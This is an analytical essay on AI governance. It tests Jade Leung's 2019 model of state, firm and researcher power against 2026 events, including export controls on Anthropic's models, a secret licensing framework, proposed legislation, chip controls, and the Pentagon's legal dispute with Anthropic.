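# Who Will Govern Advanced AI: States, Firms or Researchers?

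## Jade Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, contracts, company policies and professional norms that people use to decide which AI systems to build, who may use them and when to stop one. Three groups make most of these decisions. The state, meaning the national government with its military and security agencies, writes the law and buys AI systems. Firms develop and sell them. Researchers do the underlying science, in universities and increasingly inside firms.

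Legal authority is the recognised right to decide what AI developers build, who may use it and whether anyone stops it. Effective control is the practical power to decide these things, whoever holds the legal right. A government can forbid the export of a program and still fail to stop its spread, because software is easy to copy. A company has no public mandate, but it can refuse a contract and leave an army without a tool that the army has the right to buy.

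Leung's (2019) doctoral thesis in international relations, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, draws on earlier technologies to consider who would hold power over AI. She submitted it at the University of Oxford in July 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Her central claim is that technologies of a certain type go through a recognisable pattern of politics, with similar alliances and quarrels at similar stages, and that this pattern supports predictions about AI. She expects that the state's control will grow, firms will divide over working with the state, and researchers will lose influence.

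### Which technologies count

Leung calls this type of technology a *strategic general purpose technology*, meaning that it has very wide use, could bring vast economic value and could substantially affect national security. Each part of the definition explains why one of the actors gets involved. Firms invest because developers can capture the economic value. The definition therefore excludes transport infrastructure, for example, because its benefits go mostly to the wider economy. The state gets involved for security reasons if the technology is either militarily useful or dangerous. The danger can come from malicious use, accidents, or slower effects such as a competition in which everyone neglects safety standards. Researchers stay involved because a technology with so many uses keeps raising new scientific questions. Wide use also means that the same product can serve civilian and military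 buyers.

Leung rated seven candidates on economic value, relevance to security and breadth of use. Biotechnology and cryptography, the science of codes that protect information, scored high on all three. Aerospace scored high on value and security and moderate on breadth. She chose these three as her cases and studied their development in the United States. She excluded nuclear technology because its uses are narrow, and microprocessors because she rated their relevance to security as low.

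### What each actor wants and holds

Leung gives each actor fixed goals, then asks what helps it reach them and what stands in its way. Of the four factors she considers, research funding, the legislative environment and public concern are each a resource to some actors and a constraint on others, while innovation capacity is a resource to all three. The table shows how she classifies each factor for each actor, and the change she expects as the technology matures.

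| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Economic growth, military leadership, lower risk | Profit | Research |
| Research funding | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Constraint, unchanged |
| Innovation capacity | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Resource, shrinking |
| Legislative environment | Resource, growing | Constraint, tightening | Constraint, tightening |
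| Public concern | Constraint, tightening | Constraint, tightening | Resource, unchanged |

Governments tolerate more risk than private investors, so they provide most of the funding while a discovery's commercial prospects are uncertain. Private funding follows once those prospects are clearer. Researchers need outside funding throughout, and a change of funder only changes the constraints on their work. Public grants carry legal conditions, while private funders tend to limit basic research and open publication.

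Innovation capacity, the ability to advance the frontier of a technology, shifts to firms as the work moves from discovery to products and as firms build up infrastructure and proprietary technology. Law favours the state because only the state can change it. A mature industry is also easier to regulate than a young one because it has specific products and institutions that lawmakers can name in a statute. Public concern acts on governments through voters and on firms through customers and staff. Researchers can benefit from this concern by presenting themselves as pursuing knowledge for the common good.

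### Three phases

These shifts take place over a life cycle. In the *emergence and promise* stage, discoveries from several fields together open up an area of research whose value nobody can yet estimate. The government pays for most of the work, and universities and state laboratories carry it out.

*Commercialisation and proliferation* begins when the technology's economic value is clear enough to attract business. The signs are the first private firms, more patents filed by researchers, and growing private investment. Markets and supply chains then spread across borders, and researchers come to see themselves more as members of an international community than as employees of one university or agency. Armed forces take a stronger interest, often after somebody has used the technology successfully in combat. Rival states build their own capabilities, narrowing the leading country's advantage.

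The last phase, *consolidation and contestation*, usually begins when a sudden, conspicuous failure or act of misuse frightens the public and gives the government the momentum to regulate. Meanwhile, a few firms come to dominate the market as fewer new companies enter and more merge. Leung dates this phase in biotechnology from 2001, the year of the anthrax attacks in the United States. She dates AI's first phase from 1956 to 2012 and its second from 2013, so in 2019 AI had not yet entered the last phase, when friction between government and industry is sharpest.

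### Synergy and conflict

In the thesis, two actors have a *synergy* when their goals align and one has what the other lacks. They have a *conflict* when their goals diverge and at least one can hinder the other. Two actors can have both at once, as the state and firms do.

A government may want a company's satellites, ciphers or image-recognition systems for its armed forces because its own laboratories can no longer build anything as good. The company wants revenue, so their interests align, increasingly so as the product improves. But the company also wants to sell abroad, where the largest growth may be, and the government fears that a foreign rival will use the product against it. The law is a resource the company cannot match, and the government can use it to impose export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign persons.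 As the product improves, the government therefore depends more on the company and has more reason to restrain it. American satellite makers, for example, sold to the Pentagon while Washington tightened the rules on their exports.

Leung expects a second conflict between the state and firms when the public objects to companies that supply the military. She applies the same reasoning to researchers' relationships with the state and with firms. The state starts out as the researchers' patron and later tries to stop their knowledge from leaving the country. Firms take over as patrons, then clash with researchers over the ethics and social effects of the firms' products.

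### How the model fared against history

Leung's summary tables compare her model with the record on 17 points about the actors in each of the three cases. The record deviates from the model in 14 of these 51 comparisons, and half of the deviations come from aerospace. It also deviates in five of the 21 comparisons about relationships between actors. The entries are her own qualitative judgements of whether a factor rose, fell, stayed level or played no part, so the counts indicate where the model fits poorly but are not a measured success rate.

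The shift in funding was the best-supported part of the model. Private money displaced public money in all three cases, though less starkly in cryptography, where early research had never cost much. Firms' capacity to innovate also rose in all three. In each case, the state came to depend on commercial products and tried harder to keep them from spreading abroad.

Leung's table shows no change in legislation for aerospace, where existing aviation rules had already provided a basis for regulation, so the trend towards tighter law is less consistent than she describes.

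The evidence for the role of public concern in Leung's model is weak. Fear of bioterrorism pushed the government to regulate biotechnology, and worries about privacy led some technology companies to refuse to cooperate with the security agencies, but she judges the evidence inconclusive because the pattern did not recur reliably. A backlash against firms for selling to the state appeared only in cryptography, and she calls that hypothesis weakly supported. Researchers clashed with firms over ethics and social consequences only in biotechnology, where they argued about patents and openness. These results matter for AI because much of the case for researchers' influence assumes that they can rally the public against an employer or a government.

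She draws three corrections from the misfits:

- Origin matters. In a defence-first technology, such as aerospace or cryptography, the state puts military strength and security risks ahead of economic growth from the start. In a civilian-first technology, such as biotechnology, it thinks about growth first and security later.
- The state's weight as a customer matters. Aerospace companies could rarely survive without government contracts, and this dependence let the state impose rules against their interests. Biotechnology and cryptography firms earned only a small share of their revenue from government.
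- Firms differ. Large consumer brands such as Apple and Google responded to public opinion, while less visible service providers and infrastructure operators handed user data to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service.

### The predictions for AI

Leung classes AI as a civilian-first technology. It began as an academic project, and its military value became central for the US government only with a defence strategy that the Pentagon announced in 2014. Funding had already shifted to companies. In 2017 Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development and Alphabet, Google's parent, $13.9 billion. Leung contrasts these sums with the $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems in the 2019 federal budget. The figures are not directly comparable, because the company totals cover all their research, but the shift towards companies is hardly in doubt.

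From here she makes three predictions, which she describes as conservative by design. They extend old trends and deliberately leave out unprecedented events.

Leung predicts that the state, motivated by rivalry with China, will use tools such as export controls to constrain AI firms and researchers and keep technology, knowledge and talent from American adversaries. She expects the state to have "some success" using its legislative power, but she expects export controls to have limited effect, particularly on software, because they did so little to contain cryptography. She also expects firms to resent the cost and scientists to resent the interference. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) wrote about the subject for national-security readers in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, published in August 2019, when the US government was looking for ways to keep its technological lead.

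Leung predicts that AI firms will split into those willing to cooperate with the state on defence and security and those unwilling to. The willing firms will tend to be less visible or less sensitive to public opinion. She cites contracts already held by BAE Systems, Raytheon and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, whose award was worth $886 million. She acknowledges that several of her examples are traditional defence contractors. Counting such firms makes the prediction easy to satisfy. A government that wants the most capable models needs the few companies that can build them, and other willing contractors are a poor substitute if those few refuse.

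Finally, Leung predicts that AI researchers will become less influential over time. This went against the prevailing view in 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Leung suspects that this was an anomaly. Despite staff protests, Amazon kept selling facial recognition to government customers and Microsoft kept its contracts with the immigration authorities. The defence start-up Anduril also began work on Maven, so Google's withdrawal did not end the programme. Leung expects security law to restrict researchers further through visa rules, reviews before publication, and "deemed export" rules, which treat sharing controlled knowledge with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

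Her own corrections fit poorly with the forecast of a stronger state. In aerospace, the US government's power came largely from its purchases, whereas the big AI companies of 2019 earned most of their money from private customers. She also thinks it plausible that governments are slower to constrain industries that began as civilian ones, though she says she cannot test this with her cases. The forecast therefore depends heavily on competition with China overcoming both disadvantages.

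Leung admits that AI could be an exception to her model, and she describes one way each actor could do better than it implies. Firms could become unprecedentedly powerful if advanced AI brought vast wealth to a single company. Exceptional tension between the United States and China could let the state direct domestic industry with far more coordination and success than she predicts. AI researchers, who are unusually international and committed to a mission, could become a coordinated political force. These admissions are reasonable, but they make the model hard to refute because they allow for almost any outcome, so it works better as a statement of what to expect by default.

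### How much weight the method can bear

Leung says she based the initial model on existing literature and "general intuition", then used the three cases both to corroborate and to refine it. The model's agreement with those cases is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if she had fixed the model beforehand. The refinements have the same problem, since each explains misfits in the cases that suggested it, and there was no fourth historical case left to test them on.

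AI might have served as that test, but Leung's assessment of it follows the model very closely. In her table for AI, every entry on funding, innovation, law and public concern matches the general theory, but two of the entries fit her accompanying text less well. The table shows the state's innovation capacity falling, though she writes that the state never had capacity in AI comparable to that of firms and researchers. It also shows researchers' capacity falling, though she writes that a shortage of talent made their capacity valuable at the time and that this might change.

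The choice of cases also limits the conclusions. All three are American, which suits her interest in a leading technological power but gives little guidance on China, where firms have a different relationship with the government, or on countries that mostly import their AI. Leaving out microprocessors is probably a bigger limitation. Her doubts about export controls come from cryptography, where the controlled item was often information that anyone could copy, whereas chips depend on scarce machinery. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified chip-manufacturing equipment as a likely and highly effective point of control. Leung may be right that software is hard to control and still understate what the state can do through hardware.

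Another difficulty is that "researchers" has a broader meaning in the AI chapter than in the general model. The general model includes only people in academic and non-profit institutions. The AI chapter adds scientists and engineers employed by firms, and the evidence of their influence comes largely from staff protests. Academics depend on grants and speak with some independence, while employees can be dismissed but can also resign, refuse a project or take scarce skills to a competitor. In the general model, a professor who joins Google shifts innovation capacity from researchers to firms. Under the broader definition, the professor is still a researcher and may have gained leverage by moving. The prediction of declining influence is therefore much better supported for universities than for the technical staff of AI companies.

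The model's largest gap on the question of effective control is that it describes when actors will clash but gives little indication of who will win. Leung lists whether such conflicts resolve predictably as one of her open questions. Her table gives aerospace and cryptography the same upward arrow for the state's efforts to stop firms from spreading their technology, although satellite exporters gave way and cryptography spread anyway.

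## The case that states will take control

The argument that governments will end up controlling advanced AI has three premises. The first is that advanced AI will determine which countries are secure. The second is that states do not leave whatever determines their security to private owners. The third is that in a dispute with a company, only the state can change the law or send in the police. If all three are right, companies will control advanced AI only until officials understand what the companies have built.

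Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment fund, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected alarm in Washington to grow as that date approached, and by 2027 or 2028 he expected some kind of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He called it an "insane proposition" that the US government would leave this to a start-up. He did not insist on a particular legal form. The companies might keep their owners and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or they might enter a joint venture with it. Washington has announced no such project so far, but the period he forecast has at least another year left.

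Gideon Futerman replied in 2024 that the essays encourage the race they describe, because governments that see AI as a struggle for national survival will find it harder to cooperate on safety. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, doubted that there would be full nationalization, in which the state owns the companies or commands them directly. They expected "soft" nationalization, in which the government adds contracts, licences and security rules until it has much of the control that ownership would bring.

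History supports the soft version. The United States put fissile material under a government monopoly in 1946, but private companies have built most American warplanes, missiles and satellites, under government contracts and secrecy rules. The premise about private owners is therefore too strong. States insist on controlling what matters to their security, but they have often done so without owning it.

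### What happened to the satellite makers

In 1962, Congress had to decide whether communications satellites should be publicly or privately owned. One bill proposed full state ownership, and another would have given the system to the existing telecommunications companies. Congress chose the Kennedy administration's compromise, which created Comsat, a for-profit company with a near-monopoly. Comsat had to accept presidential supervision and State Department guidance.

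In 1959 the big telecommunications firms spent more on space research than NASA did, so the companies were not technically weak. Leung attributes the state's strength to its importance as a customer.

The dispute over satellite exports to China tests this explanation. In 1989 Congress barred the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets unless the president granted a waiver. The industry lobbied hard, and for some years it succeeded. President Clinton exempted several companies from new sanctions in 1994 and then put the head of Hughes, a satellite maker, in charge of an export council. In 1996 he moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to the industry.

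That same year a Chinese rocket exploded with an American satellite on board. Hughes and another manufacturer, Loral, shared what they had learned about the failure with their Chinese counterparts. When this came out in 1998, critics said it could help China build better missiles. Congress returned licensing to the State Department and classed all communications satellites, their components and related research as munitions. The rules delayed shipments of even harmless parts such as screws. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 65% in 1997–1999 to 40% in 2001–2002, though foreign competitors were improving anyway. Neither investigation produced conclusive evidence, but Loral paid $20 million and Hughes $32 million to keep their chance of future licences. Most commercial satellites did not return to Commerce's list until 2014.

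Commercial revenue from space overtook government revenue in 1996, shortly before the industry lost this fight, so the state's importance as a customer only partly explains the loss. The companies also needed the state's permission to sell abroad.

AI firms depend on the state for revenue much less than aerospace firms do. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI firms contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small beside what they earn from private customers. But they need the state's permission to bring in foreign researchers, build data centres and power lines, and serve customers abroad. If aerospace is a guide, this dependence may be enough for the state to take control.

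### Licensing without a licensing law

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the current American arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, a classified threshold determines which models are covered. Trump also disclaimed any mandatory licensing in the order. Just Security points out that a compulsory permit would have needed some basis in statute.

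Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable, the version for general use, had been out for three days. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

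On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. It had told the government who they were, and it said the government had requested the limited release. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic on June 30. The company had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and access began to return on July 1. A week later the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret.

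Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that these steps amount to licensing only when taken together. That seems right about their effect. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, so its consent is weak evidence of what it would have done freely. But "licensing" is too favourable a term, because a normal licence comes with published criteria and a way to appeal, and companies here had neither.

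The legal basis is also shaky. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Export law applies most clearly to model weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of a model. But Fable's customers never received the weights. They sent requests to Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that in May 2025 Trump's own Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

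Anthropic complied at once, and the controls ended before any court ruled on them. The government had effective control over the two models for nearly three weeks, though nobody has established that it had the legal authority.

### Why Commerce acted

Leung's prediction was about the spread of AI to American adversaries. The form of the June 12 order, including its treatment of foreign staff, closely fits that prediction, but the stated reason for the order fits less well.

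David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government had known about before the release and which other public models had too.

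If the jailbreak was the real concern, a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because a criminal in Ohio could use it just as well as a foreign intelligence service. The ban makes more sense if officials expected it to take the model down entirely. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, which is hard to explain if it was mainly worried about adversaries getting such models.

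Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other claims, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order continued the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The first claim does concern spread, though to an ally. Commerce also referred to "diversion risks" when it lifted the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product ends up with someone who should not have it.

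Any of these accounts could be true, but in the official one the state's action was closer to a product recall, using the law that happened to be available. The episode supports Leung's view of which tool the state uses, but only partly supports Leung's view of why.

### The accord and the bills

Since the summer the administration has relied more on agreements. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord on September 29. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force meant to carry it out. The companies have until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, but the accord is nonbinding, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White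 House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. In that case the firms would write much of the content of the standards, while the state set the deadlines.

Congress could replace all this with a statute. Three proposals were on the table in early December 2026, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the law requires:

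- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify models. It began in July as a bipartisan bill, but Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led it, has not joined Representative Lori Trahan's revised version.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, and would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It comes closest to writing the current practice into law.
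- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE draft is the only one with a Republican backer. Its emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, and the models it was written for will be well out of date by then. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so hearings are likely. A law would still need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Trump can already halt models informally, so it isn't obvious why he would accept rules for doing so.

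### Chips

The state's strongest physical means of controlling AI is the supply of computing chips. Frontier models need many thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only producer of the machines that print their finest circuits. The data centres that house the chips are hard to hide because they are large and use enormous amounts of electricity. Developers also keep needing new chips, and a government can block the next shipment. Computing power also appeals to regulators because it is measurable and known before training starts, as Tech Policy Press notes.

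Government control over AI chips can fail in several ways. Chips can be smuggled or resold. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had been unaware of it. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and developers can improve a finished model with relatively little additional computing power. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them.

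An article in Lawfare calls the American chip controls a cautionary tale. After three years of tightening restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. This is limited evidence that the controls failed, because usage on one platform depends heavily on price and the gap might have narrowed faster without them. Still, the controls have not preserved a large American lead.

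Leung's first prediction has held up fairly well. The American state has asserted more control, and it used the tool she named. Her doubts about controlling software still apply to any model that people can download and run on their own machines, as users did with cryptography. But Fable ran on servers its maker controlled, so a single letter to the company was enough to remove it worldwide.

She also expected firms to resent the controls, and Anthropic did object. But its attitude was more mixed than she expected. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block AI models that pose unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The state has mainly gained the power to stop things. It does not choose what the companies build, and in June it apparently learned of the jailbreak from one of Anthropic's investors.

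### China and the European Union

The Chinese state has had a formal approval system for longer. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added duties on AI governance, according to the newsletter techieray. The Communist Party also has informal influence through party committees inside firms and small state shareholdings in some of them. China probably comes closer to state control of AI than any other major power, though the companies remain largely in private hands. The 2023 rules exempt research and products that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, so the state controls what citizens can use more tightly than what laboratories develop.

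The European Union regulates access to its market. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the market. When Anthropic disclosed an earlier Mythos model in April, the Commission relied on the law's cybersecurity duties and supported a staged release, techieray reports. But most of the leading developers are American. In June Europeans lost access to Fable because of a decision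 in Washington that the EU could not have reversed under the AI Act.

### Public ownership

Some writers want the state to go beyond regulation. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the American government should seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He thinks a few untrustworthy people control a technology that some of their own researchers believe could kill everyone, while the public cannot see what happens inside the laboratories. He treats this as a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and direct scarce materials. His plan would need at least a new law, because the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953 and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

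Some proposals are less drastic. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with companies about federal stakes or profit-sharing. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have long favoured a public option, in which public bodies build their own models and leave the private companies in place. Citizens would then have an alternative to private models, but a public option would not empower the state to stop a dangerous one.

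Adam Thierer rejects every form of government ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He counts equity stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalization, though Cheng and Katzke use the term differently. He argues that a society finds out which ideas work through competition. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to pursue. He would rather address the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

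Thierer's argument is persuasive about innovation, and a state that owned one laboratory would have an obvious motive to hold back the others. His argument is weaker on safety, because a competitor's better product would not contain a dangerous model that is already in use, and general regulation may come too late to do so. Ackerman objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but confiscation would put their models directly under the president who commands it. Conner worries that, under the secret framework, an administration could give its own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party. A president whose government owned the laboratories could do that without the companies' cooperation.

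## The case that firms will keep control

Private companies own or rent the data centres that a government would need to run advanced AI itself, and they employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model. The case for firms keeping control is that the state can restrict and threaten these companies, but it cannot replace them or be sure what there is to forbid unless they disclose it.

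Company spending has grown greatly since 2017, when, in Leung's comparison, Amazon and Alphabet each spent roughly $15 billion on research. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These figures are not directly comparable with research spending, and Amazon's includes warehouses. But Alphabet's planned capital spending is roughly fifteen times its 2017 capital spending of about $13 billion. By comparison, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget.

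Firms also know more than governments about the most advanced models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The June executive order ties government access to a model's release, so it gives the government little access to models that a company keeps for its own use.

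In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued that companies were better suited than governments to solve AI's collective action problems, in which everyone gains from shared restraint but each party does better by abandoning it. Three months later she submitted the thesis in which she predicted a stronger state. That prediction is compatible with her earlier argument, which was about who should lead rather than who will.

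### How cryptography escaped

Cryptography is the historical case that most favours the firms. Until the 1970s, American research on it belonged almost entirely to the government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at MIT soon turned it into a usable algorithm, RSA.

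The National Security Agency tried to contain the research. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that papers at its next conference might break the law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency tried to classify two outside inventors' patent applications, then backed down after public protests. It settled for a voluntary scheme in which academics sent in papers before publication. According to Leung, the agency suggested changes to fewer than a tenth of them.

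The NSA had more success with technical standards. Before IBM's cipher became the national Data Encryption Standard in 1977, the agency got IBM to shorten the key by more than half. A shorter key leaves fewer possibilities to try, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke the standard by searching through them with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Many people also suspected that the NSA's changes to the cipher's inner workings were sabotage, but the changes turned out to strengthen it against an attack that was then secret.

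In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip. The chip would strongly encrypt phone calls, but the government would keep copies of the keys and could use them with legal authorisation. Firms that adopted it would get easier export rules. All but two of the 320 public comments were hostile. Companies doubted that any foreign customer would buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and AT&T researchers found that users could bypass the government's access mechanism. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices, and other customers bought fewer than 8,000. A second version, in which private companies would hold the keys, also failed.

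Export controls lasted longer. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but only weaker versions abroad, and many made a single weak product for both markets. An industry count found 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and contributors as far away as Amsterdam and Auckland helped improve it. Prosecutors began investigating him for export violations in 1993 and dropped the case in 1996. Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program, and courts at two levels agreed that the rules violated his freedom of speech. The government relaxed the controls in 1998 and relaxed them much further in January 2000, before Bernstein's case reached a final judgment.

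Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had kept weakening commercial encryption in secret after losing the public argument. Reuters reported that the agency had paid the company RSA $10 million to make a flawed random-number generator the default in RSA's products. Anyone who can predict the random numbers can work out the encryption keys. The NSA could still get some of what it wanted from a willing firm.

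Governments failed to control encryption because ordinary computers could run it, copying it was free, and competent mathematicians anywhere could rebuild it from published papers. Open-weight models share the first two properties to some degree, and stolen weights would too. A closed frontier model such as Fable has none of the three, and rebuilding one takes billions of dollars.

Cryptography supports the case for firms less than it first appears to, because PGP escaped the state's control without coming under any company's. A closed AI model stays under its developer's control, but the Fable order showed how easily a government can exert authority over the developer.

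### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's contracts of July 2025 went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, all well-known firms. Leung had expected AI firms to split over working with the state, with the less visible ones willing. Anthropic was initially as willing as the others. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

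Drawing on the appeals court's opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, using an authority that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) says is normally reserved for foreign adversaries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Trump and Hegseth also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even work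 unrelated to the military.

The government argued that a supplier should not decide how an elected president's armed forces operate. Officials pointed to an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. They said this made them doubt that the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic said the episode reflected a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch".

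Two courts reached different results under different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A week later a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). A separate designation under a 2018 procurement law was still in force, and on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1.

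The majority's reasoning amounts to an official description of the control a developer has in practice. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot rely for ever on an old version "trapped in amber", as the judges put it. The company can therefore always change what the military's tool will do, and under the majority's reading of the law its motives do not matter. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as covering deliberate subversion, and she saw none in a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels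 that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's rivals were ready to sell to the Pentagon, so it did not have to wait for the courts. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the company also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Many users deleted ChatGPT in protest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic. The company tightened the wording on surveillance but kept the contract. Google, which left Project Maven in 2018, reportedly signed a classified agreement in April.

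Leung was therefore right that firms would divide, but she misjudged how. The willing sellers included the maker of the best-known AI product in the world. Less visible contractors such as Palantir also mattered, partly because the military got the frontier companies' models through them. The split was also less clear-cut than she expected. Anthropic wanted to sell on conditions, and some others in the industry supported it in court. Anthropic (2026) listed OpenAI employees among its supporters in its appeal brief, and the Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief on its side.

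The dispute shows the limits of a single firm's power. Anthropic never accepted the terms, but it could not keep frontier AI from the armed forces while three competitors were willing to supply it. The state depends heavily on the group of companies that can build these models and much less on any one of them.

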